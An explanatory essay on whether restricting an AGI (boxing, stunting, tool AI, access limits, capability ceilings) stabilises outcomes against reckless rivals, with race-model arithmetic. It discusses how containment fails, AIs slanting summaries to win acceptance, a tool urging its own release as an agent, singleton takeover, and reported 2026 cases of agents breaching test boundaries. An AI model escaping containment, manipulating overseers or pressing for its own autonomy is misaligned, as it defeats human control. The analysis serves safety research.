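# Does restricting an AGI's capabilities stabilise the outcome when riskier competitors exist?

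## What does it mean to restrict an AGI, and what would a stable outcome be?

Capability restriction means deliberately limiting what an AI can do, is allowed to do or can access. Measures range from running a program on a computer with no network connection to a company deciding not to build its next model. The idea has a long history in AI safety, and so do doubts about it. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge called confinement impractical in 1993. Most of the older discussion concerns a single developer and a single machine, and the problem is harder when there is a second developer.

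Suppose a careful developer has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The developer keeps the system off the internet, allows it only to answer questions, and has decided not to train a stronger successor. A rival accepts none of these limits. Its system acts on its own and is more capable, or soon will be. That system is also more likely to cause a disaster, because the rival's engineers spent less time finding out what it would do.

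The careful developer's limits bind only the careful developer, while the rival's risk falls on everyone. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence and who gets her share of the danger all the same. They also describe why restraint is hard to keep up in such a situation. Developers who are racing to be first put less into safety research, tolerate fewer delays for installing and testing controls, and have less room for controls that use up computing power or hamper performance. Many restrictions are controls of that sort. (Formal race models try to work out how strong the pressure is.)

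AGI means AI at roughly the human level, whereas Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses its title word for any intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field of interest. Bostrom and colleagues add that early versions might quickly build better ones, in an "intelligence explosion", though they assume this rather than argue for it. The difference matters here because much of the writing on restriction was written with superintelligence in mind, and confinement that could not hold a superintelligence might hold an AGI for a good while.

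### Limiting abilities and shaping motives

The usual starting point is the ninth chapter of Bostrom's book, which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 13* (2014). The chapter describes two problems of delegation. A sponsor who pays for an AI project has to get the developers to do what the sponsor wants, as any employer does. The developers then have to get the AI to do what they want. Employers usually watch how their employees behave, but this is unreliable with an AI, since a clever enough system could behave well for as long as it needed to.

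Bostrom saw two ways to deal with the developers' problem. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants to do. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher, 2014) explains that a developer can either limit the machine's abilities so far that its motives stop mattering, or make its motives benevolent.

The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists the methods that Bostrom counted as capability control:

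- boxing, which cuts down the contact between the AI and the world;
- incentives, which arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation pays;
- stunting, which weakens its faculties or starves it of information;
- tripwires, which are tests that lead to a shutdown if the AI crosses some boundary.

Motivation selection also has four forms, according to the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method*. In direct specification, the developers write the rules or goals themselves. In indirect normativity, they write a procedure the AI can use to work out what to value. Domesticity means giving the AI modest aims, so it has little reason to act beyond its task. Augmentation starts with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a human mind, and makes it smarter.

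Capability control is appealing because nobody has to solve the problem of machine motives first. But in a summary of the same chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher explains that either kind of control has to be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain.

The line between the two families is blurry. An AI under an incentive scheme can misbehave but expects to be worse off if it does. A domestic AI stays within its limits because of what it wants, yet an outside observer would call it restricted. A developer building a task AGI, a general system that does only the limited jobs its operators set, would probably use methods from both families. So "restriction" in the broad sense covers all of Bostrom's capability control and part of his motivation selection. It also covers limits on who may use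 the AI and on what the developer itself will build, which fall outside his scheme.

Bostrom's two problems of delegation involve a sponsor, a developer and an AI. There is no rival in either of them.

### Five kinds of restriction

Restrictions fall into about five kinds, depending on what the developer holds back. A real system may well have several at once.

Containment limits the channels between the AI and the outside world. The standard example is an Oracle AI, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper reports that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. At least one channel must stay open, because a system that affects nothing is of no use to its owner.

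Bostrom uses "stunting" to mean limiting an AI's ability by giving it slower hardware, less memory or less knowledge. One member of Grace's reading group proposed an AI that grows up ignorant of computers, chip design, weapons and genetics, with an automatic censor that blanks out such material wherever it appears, including in the AI's own memory. The commenter thought it would make an excellent service robot and wouldn't know how to break into anything if it escaped. Another member doubted that programming ability could be removed so cleanly, since grasping structure is probably part of general intelligence. That objection seems right to me for designs of this type generally, because abilities are linked and a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information.

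Limiting an AGI's scope or autonomy leaves its abilities intact but narrows the jobs it may do, or its freedom to do them unsupervised. The familiar example is tool AI, which answers questions or performs narrow functions and has no goals it pursues on its own. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes Google's search, email and storage as a primitive example of many tools in one ecosystem with no agent among them. A cruder version is a compulsory pause. Another member of the reading group suggested programming an AI to halt and wait for instructions as soon as it is 99.95% sure that it has improved on its objective by at least 1%, so that the operators can see where things are heading before much damage is done.

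Limiting access restricts who can use an AGI's full capabilities without changing the system itself. For example, a developer might give a few vetted laboratories the full system and sell everyone else a version that refuses questions about pathogens. This helps prevent misuse but does little about an AI with bad aims of its own, because the full system is still running.

The last kind of restriction is a capability ceiling, where the developer declines to build anything stronger than a set level. Bostrom's tripwires, which may test for behaviour, ability or content, can serve this purpose. A tripwire works as a ceiling if it tests for an ability, such as doing the developer's own AI research unaided, and the developer responds by ending training. Unlike the other kinds, a ceiling means the developer never creates the dangerous system, though others might.

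### Local and global solutions

All five share the difficulty that they restrict only the AI in that building. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green classify solutions by their reach. A local solution affects only one AI, while a global solution ensures that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. They count both boxing and alignment, the effort to give an AI goals that fit human ones, as local, so local solutions include methods from both of Bostrom's families.

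Even a perfect box, one that leaks nothing and holds an AI that cannot talk its operators into anything, has no effect on what an unboxed system does when a rival switches it on in another country. A simpler safeguard has the same limit. Grace quotes Brian Clegg, a reviewer of Bostrom's book, who wondered why people could not pull the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. That may work for a machine on a developer's own grid, but the developer has no such access to a competitor's grid.

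Turchin and colleagues conclude that a local solution that nobody can apply globally cannot by itself determine the course of history. Grace made a similar point about capability control five years earlier. She wrote that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that an unconstrained AI overtakes the controlled one as soon as someone else is less careful. On this view, restriction, like slowing AI research, is useful as long as people use the time to look for something better.

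She added that this might be too pessimistic. A controlled AI could turn out to be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shares its owner's goals, or it could at least help in reaching a more stable situation. She doesn't argue for either possibility in her note. In the first case, the careful developer need not fall behind, and in the second, falling behind may matter less.

A political scientist who joined the discussion complained that the other participants kept writing "we" and "us", as if all AI engineers would behave in similar, benign ways, which is a fair complaint about much of this literature. Politics always has a "them", the commenter wrote, and even within one country the security agencies keep secrets from each other and compete for funding.

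According to Turchin and colleagues, a local solution could become global if an international agreement made everyone adopt it, or if the first AI built that way became the only global power. They note that AI safety researchers often assume the second, expecting the first superintelligence to prevent the creation of others. If it did, making one AI safe would be enough.

Restriction is hard to reconcile with this assumption. Confining an AI so that it can't harm anybody also keeps it from reaching a rival's laboratory, and an AI too weak to be a threat may be too weak to stop a dangerous rival. A careful developer who hopes to protect the world through its own system therefore has to loosen some limits while keeping others. Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" and the pivotal act are both attempts to find this balance. The AI Nanny is a powerful but limited AGI that would keep the planet under control,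 and a pivotal act is one large action that ends the period in which someone could destroy the world with AI.

The market is arguably a third mechanism in the paper. Turchin and colleagues imagine a developer selling safe, pre-trained "robotic brains" so cheaply that the economic need for other AIs shrinks, or selling safety as a service, much as firms sell antivirus software. Buyers would have a selfish reason to pay, since nobody wants to lose control of their own machine. But they admit that a buyer could use reliable safety tools to give an AI a dangerous and egoistic goal. The paper catalogues proposals and offers no model or data to support this one, and cheap safe products would do little to discourage a rival who wants superiority more than revenue.

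Their global solutions differ in how many advanced AIs end up existing. In some, there are none because a ban or some other obstacle keeps the technology from appearing. In others, the first AI prevents the rest, or many AIs watch each other and act together as a kind of police. A further group of proposals makes humans part of the AI. The careful developer's restraint could contribute to any of these outcomes, but it does not determine which one occurs.

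### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The idea that one AI might prevent all others rests partly on what Bostrom's 2014 book calls a decisive strategic advantage, a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The level required depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

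This works against the careful developer. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, so the rival's system can do irreparable harm while well below that level. A developer who wants to stop all rivals by its own strength may need to get close to that level.

An actor can also have such an advantage without using it. For a few years after 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not become a single world power, and people still argue over whether its monopoly was enough to dominate the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that a post-war plan collapsed because Stalin realised that Western-aligned members of the Security Council could easily outvote him, which would have kept the United States on top for a generation. It also reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that keep humans from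 exploiting a decisive advantage would not hold back an artificial system. For example, people are wary of staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued each additional resource as much as the last might not be.

The holder might create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

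Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody was strong enough to thwart. A moral code could also be a singleton if enough agents adopted it, favoured others who followed it, and could monitor and enforce compliance well enough that holdouts found it in their interest to join. Bostrom allows for an enormous variety of independent agents within a singleton, each with its own goals, as in a liberal democracy. He also suggests that a machine singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving people alone.

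All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first among these. A treaty that only limited AI would not meet his definition of a singleton, because it would not control taxes or territory. In practice, the difference could be small. Turchin and colleagues think that a United Nations agency able to enforce such limits would need the power to use force, and would amount to a world government designed specifically to contain AI.

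### Three meanings of "stable"

Writers on this subject often say that some measure would "stabilise" the situation, and they do not always mean the same thing. At least three meanings are in play, and it helps to give them names:

1. An outcome is *self-enforcing* if no developer gains by breaking the limit while the others keep it. Game theorists call this an equilibrium.
2. It is *final* if the danger is over for good, so that nobody will later build the system everyone was afraid of.
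3. It is *resilient* if the arrangement survives a defector or a shock, such as a theft, a change of government or a technical breakthrough.

Bostrom's moral code is self-enforcing, since even holdouts come to find compliance in their interest. The "conditional stabilization" that Bostrom and colleagues want is closer to finality. It requires that, if a failure of global coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe, someone takes the necessary drastic measures in time, such as establishing a singleton, setting up intensive global surveillance, or strictly suppressing dangerous technology and knowledge. This is still a little weaker than finality, because a surveillance regime that intercepts one attempt must be ready for the next. A singleton comes nearest to finality, since Bostrom thinks one might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let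 it prevent every internal challenge.

Whether a world of many AIs would be resilient is an open question. Turchin and colleagues ask whether a network of AIs that police each other would hold, collapse into war, or end in a dictatorship by one AI. They call a world with only two dominant AIs "semi-stable" and compare it to the Cold War.

None of the three meanings implies that the outcome is good. Human extinction is final, for example, and a bad singleton could be stable in all three senses. Bostrom's main worry about singletons is that they concentrate all the risk in one place. In a divided world, a badly run state loses ground to its competitors, its people can emigrate, and better-run countries offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would remove those corrections. For a related reason, Turchin and colleagues rank outcomes by human well-being. They put a world in which a single person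 survives, perhaps in a zoo, at the bottom of their scale and refuse to count it as acceptable.

An invented example shows how the meanings differ. Two companies agree to stop at a certain level of capability, and inspectors check their data centres. A company gains 5 units if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if it is caught. If the inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 20 = −17.5. Neither company has any reason to break the limit, so the agreement is self-enforcing.

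Adding a group outside the agreement with a 2% chance each year of building the dangerous system leaves the two companies' incentives unchanged. But the chance of getting through 35 years without that system is then 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, so the outcome is far from final.

The agreement's resilience depends on how much inspections can deteriorate before cheating becomes worthwhile. A company that cheats gains 5 if it goes undetected and loses 20 if it is caught, so it breaks even when inspectors catch one cheat in five (0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20). Suppose a new training method needs so little hardware that a company can hide it in an ordinary data centre, and the detection rate drops to one in ten. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, which gives both companies a reason to break a limit they would have kept the year before.

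## What does each restriction cost, and does it hold?

The two companies in that example kept their limit because inspectors deterred cheating. When a careful developer acts alone, nobody inspects its rival, so its limit lasts only as long as it can tolerate the performance penalty. This penalty is the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up by making its system safer.

Whether a restricted system can compete depends on the size of the penalty. If it is close to zero, the careful developer can sell a product about as good as anyone's, and a rival loses almost nothing by copying the limits. A developer with better engineers or a head start can probably still compete with a penalty of a few per cent. But if the restricted system does a tenth of the work for the same money, customers go elsewhere, and somebody has to subsidise the limit for as long as it stays in place.

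The penalty also grows as AI improves. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, applies Amdahl's law from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the remaining parts increasingly limit the overall speed. If a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can never make the firm trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

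Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, an AI does it *k* times faster, and a careful developer has someone spend an hour checking the result. The job then takes the careful developer 10/*k* + 1 hours, against 10/*k* for a rival who skips the check. If the AI is twice as fast as a person, that is six hours against five. At ten times as fast, it is two hours against one, and at a hundred times, 66 minutes against six. A developer who measures the relative penalty on a weak system will therefore badly underestimate it for a strong one, unless checking speeds up too.

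The harm from review delays also depends on the kind of work. A company that runs many jobs side by side can hire more checkers, so it pays more in wages instead of losing time. In drug development, where clinical trials take years, an extra hour of review makes almost no difference. Delay does the most harm in trading, cyber defence and war, where the decision itself can't be delayed.

### What the developer gives up

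Containment deprives the AI of live information and tools, and it slows the work because people have to carry out whatever the AI recommends. These losses matter least when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with the solution to a hard mathematical puzzle, and most when the operators must take the answer on trust. A developer could also hide the existence of humans from the AI, so that it wouldn't know there was anyone to manipulate, but an AI that knows nothing about people can't do most of the work that people pay for.

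Stunting an AGI narrows the range of things it can do. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz looks for a "Goldilocks Zone" of abilities, strong enough to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe. One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them on cells or small lab-grown organs. It needs to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it must not be good at modelling human psychology or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. A trustworthy person or a conventional program assesses each experiment for safety before it runs.

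The developer has to do this work again for each field, and has to know the field well enough to predict what the AI could do in it. For that reason Mateusz rules out handing over AI safety research as a whole, though some easily checked parts of it might qualify. This is a serious loss for a careful developer who hoped that its AI would do the safety research. Mateusz also describes "high-risk" fields, where the useful abilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones. Software engineering is one, since an AI that is good at finding flaws in code can use that skill to repair them or to exploit them.

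Restricting a system to one task may carry no penalty in some fields. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, is superhuman at its task, and Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. It is less clear whether a developer can keep a *general* system weak in chosen areas. Mateusz points out that o1, an OpenAI model, could answer doctoral-level questions but failed to play perfect noughts and crosses. However, nobody created that gap deliberately, and developers usually try to close such gaps, so it is weak evidence that anyone could maintain one.

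A developer that limits access to a model keeps the capabilities it built but loses some sales. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. OpenAI (2026) claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model is the state of the art in cybersecurity, but the version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers gets the full cyber abilities. Security staff outside that group have to use a weaker tool. Outsiders can't easily tell how much revenue OpenAI loses. OpenAI also plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, so it does not treat the present limits as permanent.

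A capability ceiling means giving up whatever the stronger system would have done. Aguirre, who wants governments to hold off AGI until people can build it safely, concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which he considers a real loss. He thinks the loss would otherwise be surprisingly small, and quotes the economist Michael Webb, a former DeepMind researcher, who guessed that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth. Even if Webb is right, that growth doesn't go to the company that stopped, because it has to compete for customers with whoever is selling the better model.

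### Why tools turn into agents

Limits on autonomy have attracted the most argument. The idea of tool AI goes back at least to 2011, when Holden Karnofsky raised it in a discussion. He developed it in a later essay, which Gwern quotes at length. Karnofsky describes a tool as software that calculates which action would do best by some measure and then presents the calculation to a person. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. A mapping program, for example, is a tool because it scores several routes and displays the best one, but the driver is free to ignore it. Karnofsky thought that an AGI in "tool mode" would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

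His description also shows how little separates a tool from an agent. If the calculation is the difficult part, anyone with a good tool can turn it into an agent just by adding software that executes the answer.

Gwern thinks people will take that step because agents earn more than tools that only advise. Advice about which stock to buy for the next few microseconds is of little use to a trader who wants the profit, and drivers would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. As the AI improves, the gain from removing the human grows, and at some point it pays to replace a person using a good tool with a worse system that is faster or cheaper.

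In advanced chess, a person and a program play as a team, and the person's role has shrunk over time. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the human players were mostly selecting among moves that several programs suggested. Gwern writes that around 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. Humans now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

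Gwern gives military drones as a case where the operator has strong reasons to keep people in charge. The US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that operational pressure was leading pilots to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. The Pentagon had insisted that a person would always make the decision, but by 2019 it had begun to discuss in its papers weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

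The other argument for agents is that they learn better, because they can choose what to look at next. Gwern cites a known result on a toy problem, where a learner given random examples needs a number proportional to 1/ε to reduce its error to ε, while one that picks its own needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). For example, locating a cut-off point on a line to within one part in a thousand takes about a thousand random examples. A learner that picks its own can halve the remaining interval each time by asking about its midpoint, so it needs only about ten.

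AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, showed this kind of gain in practice. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in records of human games, a task for a tool, and it reached professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it try positions that no human game contained.

Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so it does at least as well as a tool, and better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it runs long enough to make up for what it lost by exploring. Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. The proof also doesn't show how much better an agent would perform, and a careful developer can accept a small gap.

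The learning half has a more serious weakness. Many of the "actions" in Gwern's catalogue take place inside the computer. A network selects which part of a picture to examine, how long to compute, or which examples to train on next. AlphaGo played against itself in simulation. None of this requires the finished system to send emails, spend money or pursue a plan for months, which are the kinds of freedom a careful developer wants to withhold. So a developer could get much of the learning advantage without releasing an agent. The economic half is harder to answer.

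"Want" in Gwern's title is a figure of speech, since the pressure to turn tools into agents comes from the people who own and use them. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, likewise argues that the leading laboratories are building agents because it makes business sense and because their users ask for them. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool could itself suggest being used as an agent. If its owner asks for the best plan that uses the resources at hand, those resources include the AI, which may be the most powerful thing the owner has. An honest answer could well be to let the AI act.

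Owners of boxed and question-answering AIs are under the same pressure. A free system would be more useful to them, and the temptation to release it is strongest for owners with little to lose. Someone who is dying, or a government that is losing a war, may rationally accept a large risk of disaster for a small chance of rescue. Even an owner who keeps the restrictions may produce much the same outcome by following the AI's advice without question. If a patient dies, a doctor can blame the trusted diagnostic program she followed, but has to explain herself if she overruled it.

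Gwern concludes that relying on tool AI is a highly unstable equilibrium. It is not self-enforcing, in the previous section's sense, because anyone who switches to an agent gains an advantage over everyone who has not.

### Drexler's services

The fullest reply is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expects companies to go on automating AI research and development piece by piece, until the programs together can provide almost any service, including developing new services. He calls this comprehensive AI services. He argues that people who worry about AGI are wrong to expect advanced AI to arise as a single mind that rewrites itself. Agents would exist in this world, but they would be products that do bounded jobs, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

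If he is right, a careful developer gives up very little by refusing to build an AGI agent, because the services already do what customers would have wanted the agent to do. The model is also consistent with Gwern's evidence about learning. Developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to produce components that are each good at a particular task. A translator or a driving system built this way needs no goals beyond its task.

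Drexler also argues that pooling experience can reduce the burden of human checking. His example is self-driving cars. The manufacturer pools the experience of the whole fleet, so *N* cars gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time. Suppose that each common situation requires human advice when a car first meets it. That might be an intolerable burden for a single car, but it is a small one when spread over a hundred thousand cars, because the manufacturer only has to supply each piece of advice once. A person is still involved but, unlike in my trading example, not at every decision.

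Drexler makes a related distinction between tactics and strategy. Tactics in a fast-moving situation may require a machine's speed, but people can still choose the strategy at their own pace, with AI services laying out the options. He therefore finds the argument that competition will force people to give up strategic control surprisingly weak. High-frequency trading partly supports him, because the program places the orders but people still decide whether the firm should be in that market.

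Drexler himself identifies some of his model's weaknesses. He sees no clear line between agents and other systems, and he warns that services working together could start to behave like a risky agent without anyone intending it. Another weakness has emerged since 2019, because one general language model now does many jobs that seemed likely to go to separate systems.

For a careful developer with a reckless competitor, the biggest difficulty is that services capable of developing any useful program could also develop a dangerous agent. Drexler says this plainly, and he considers people who build systems with the open-ended goal of making money an especially hard problem. His economic argument is about what most customers need, so it doesn't cover a rival who wants a machine that will act on its own to make its owner rich. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes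 a later remark by Drexler that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

### Aguirre's tool AI and Bengio's Scientist AI

Aguirre defines AGI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). The danger lies in having all three at a high level. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a very capable system that only answers questions is general but passive. He would keep building systems like these and combine several into larger ones whose workings people can follow, so that no single component comes close to AGI.

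Aguirre also sets a demanding standard for tools that act by themselves. Their makers should be able to state the probability that a tool will exceed its limits and justify that number, as engineers do for aircraft. One way to do this is to prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Engineers can prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help extend this to much larger ones.

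He is less confident in his footnotes than in his main text. He writes that pushing hard on one of the properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. A self-driving car, for example, needs wide knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road, even though driving looks like a narrow task.

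Aguirre argues that humanity should wait to build AGI until it knows how to do so safely, because nearly everyone will still enjoy the benefits then, whereas a disaster is irreversible. That is persuasive if humanity decides as a whole, but if a single company waits and its rival doesn't, the company loses out and the disaster may happen anyway. Aguirre therefore relies on governments to impose limits on everyone.

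In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that they describe as trustworthy and safe by design. It would help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety, and could also serve as a guardrail around AI agents that other people build despite the risks. This second use sets the proposal apart because it offers something to a company that has already decided to sell agents. But the company has to install the guardrail, and checking each action brings back some of the delay that the company chose agents to avoid.

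These claims rest on little measurement. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can excel at one task, but not that a collection of narrow systems can match an AGI across the economy. Scientist AI was a proposal in 2025, with no finished system to compare with an agent. A proper test would give two teams the same budget, let one build an agent, limit the other to a tool, and compare what the two systems earned or discovered. Neither Gwern's examples nor the replies to them include such a test.

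### How much the surrounding software adds

A model's abilities depend partly on the software around it. Mateusz distinguishes the model from the "joint system" that affects the world. The joint system's abilities may expand when a developer adds software that lets the model act in many steps, and may shrink when someone monitors its reasoning.

Two test results from September 2026 show how large the difference can be. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies on equal terms. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the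 model keeps in view during a long task.

This is good evidence that testing a model in one set-up can seriously understate what it does in another. A developer who certifies that a system is below some ceiling therefore has to consider what an outsider could add to it. A careful developer may also be able to withhold much of the system's ability by keeping the best surrounding software private.

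However, neither harness is a safety measure, and the Standard harness exists to make comparisons fair. The 37 points therefore don't show how much Astra would lose under a real restriction, such as human approval of each action, or how much a rival would gain by removing its safeguards. The scores also come from one benchmark, and a system that does very well at puzzles might gain much less from the same software in an office or a laboratory.

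### Does the limit hold?

A restriction that relies on people to check an AI's answers can fail if they stop checking. Gwern observes that users check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and that they lose the skill to do so. Stuart Armstrong, whom Gwern cites, adds that an AI's summary of a plan may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light. Drexler replies that developers can train a system to give good advice without training it to get the advice accepted, but he concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages please their users.

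The machine may also escape its containment. In 2026, agents at several laboratories acted outside their intended test boundaries. The evaluation group METR reported this about OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), and Anadolu Agency reported it about Anthropic in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Both companies then paused some of their work. Anthropic's test environments were misconfigured, so its case is better evidence about containment as busy companies practise it than about the best containment anyone could build.

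### The overhang

Even a restriction that holds perfectly leaves an overhang, the gap between what the restricted system does and what it or a similar system could do without the restriction. The overhang matters because a working system, however limited, proves that such a system can be built. Rivals learn which approach succeeded, their investors become more willing to fund them, and the remaining step to an unrestricted system may take far fewer resources than the steps the careful developer has already completed.

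How cheap it is depends on the restriction. Suppose that a thief, a new owner or a less careful successor gets hold of the system:

| Restriction | What they have | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | A complete system | Connect it to the outside world |
| Stunting | A system with gaps | Train it on what is missing |
| Limited autonomy | A system that already makes plans | Add software that carries them out |
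| Limited access | A complete system | Remove the filters |
| Capability ceiling | A weaker system and the methods behind it | Train a stronger one |

Containment and limited access leave the largest capability overhang, because the full system already exists. This also makes them attractive to a developer, who can relax them at any time. A capability ceiling leaves the least for anyone else to take over, but it requires the developer to give up the most.

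Publishing a model makes the problem worse. If a developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, Aguirre expects users to strip out whatever safety measures they can. Restrictions on a published model would then mostly limit only the users who choose to keep them. He also thinks any level of AI capability is likely to spread in the long run, because AI is software and people find it useful.

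The overhang also supports an argument for building agents sooner. If agents are coming anyway, each year of improving tools that plan but do not act gives the first serious agents better planners to draw on, which makes the jump in ability more sudden. On this view, it is safer to introduce agents early, while they are still clumsy. The argument assumes that nobody can prevent agents, and building them early gives up time that safety researchers could have used. Still, a developer that sells an excellent planner but refuses to let it act has already built much of what a competitor needs to make an agent, which is a real drawback of tool AI.

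## What do race models say when one developer is more careful than the rest?

A developer that has a good planner and declines to turn it into an agent gives its rivals time to build one, and a lot depends on how they use that time. Game theorists have tried to work this out with race models. In these models, each developer decides how much speed to give up for safety, knowing that the others face the same choice. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would gain by changing alone. Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

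### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Suppose *n* teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The winner's safety, *s*, is also the probability that its AI works as intended. With probability 1 − *s*, the AI causes a disaster that harms everyone. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.8 scores 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. It loses to a less capable team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.3, which scores 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The winning team then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

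Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

The range µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, teams usually differ in ability by several points, and dropping every precaution gains a team only one point. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally able and the least careful one wins, so in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

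### Why information raises the risk

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Armstrong and colleagues think real AI researchers are close to this position, since they know their resources but not how hard the problem is.

If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally safe rival, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/µ. The team also loses ε/*n*, because it would have won one time in *n* anyway and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, this gives *s* = 1, so both teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

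If each team knows only its own capability *x*, equilibrium safety becomes *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is *x*/2 in the example. A team with capability 1.8 chooses safety 0.9, because it will probably win and doesn't want a disaster when it does. A team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2, because it has little chance of winning unless it takes more risk. The more capable team still wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3.

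If everyone's capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* minus the lead, and its payoff is then that same amount. Letting the leader win would give it *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore better for the second team only when *s* is greater than the lead divided by *e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams in the example, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

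Their formulas also show what happens with less enmity or more teams. Here µ is 2 throughout, and safety can never exceed 1.

| What teams know | Equilibrium safety of the winner | Risk: 2 teams, *e* = 1 | Risk: 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | Risk: 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | lead/*e* | 42% | 23% | 67% |

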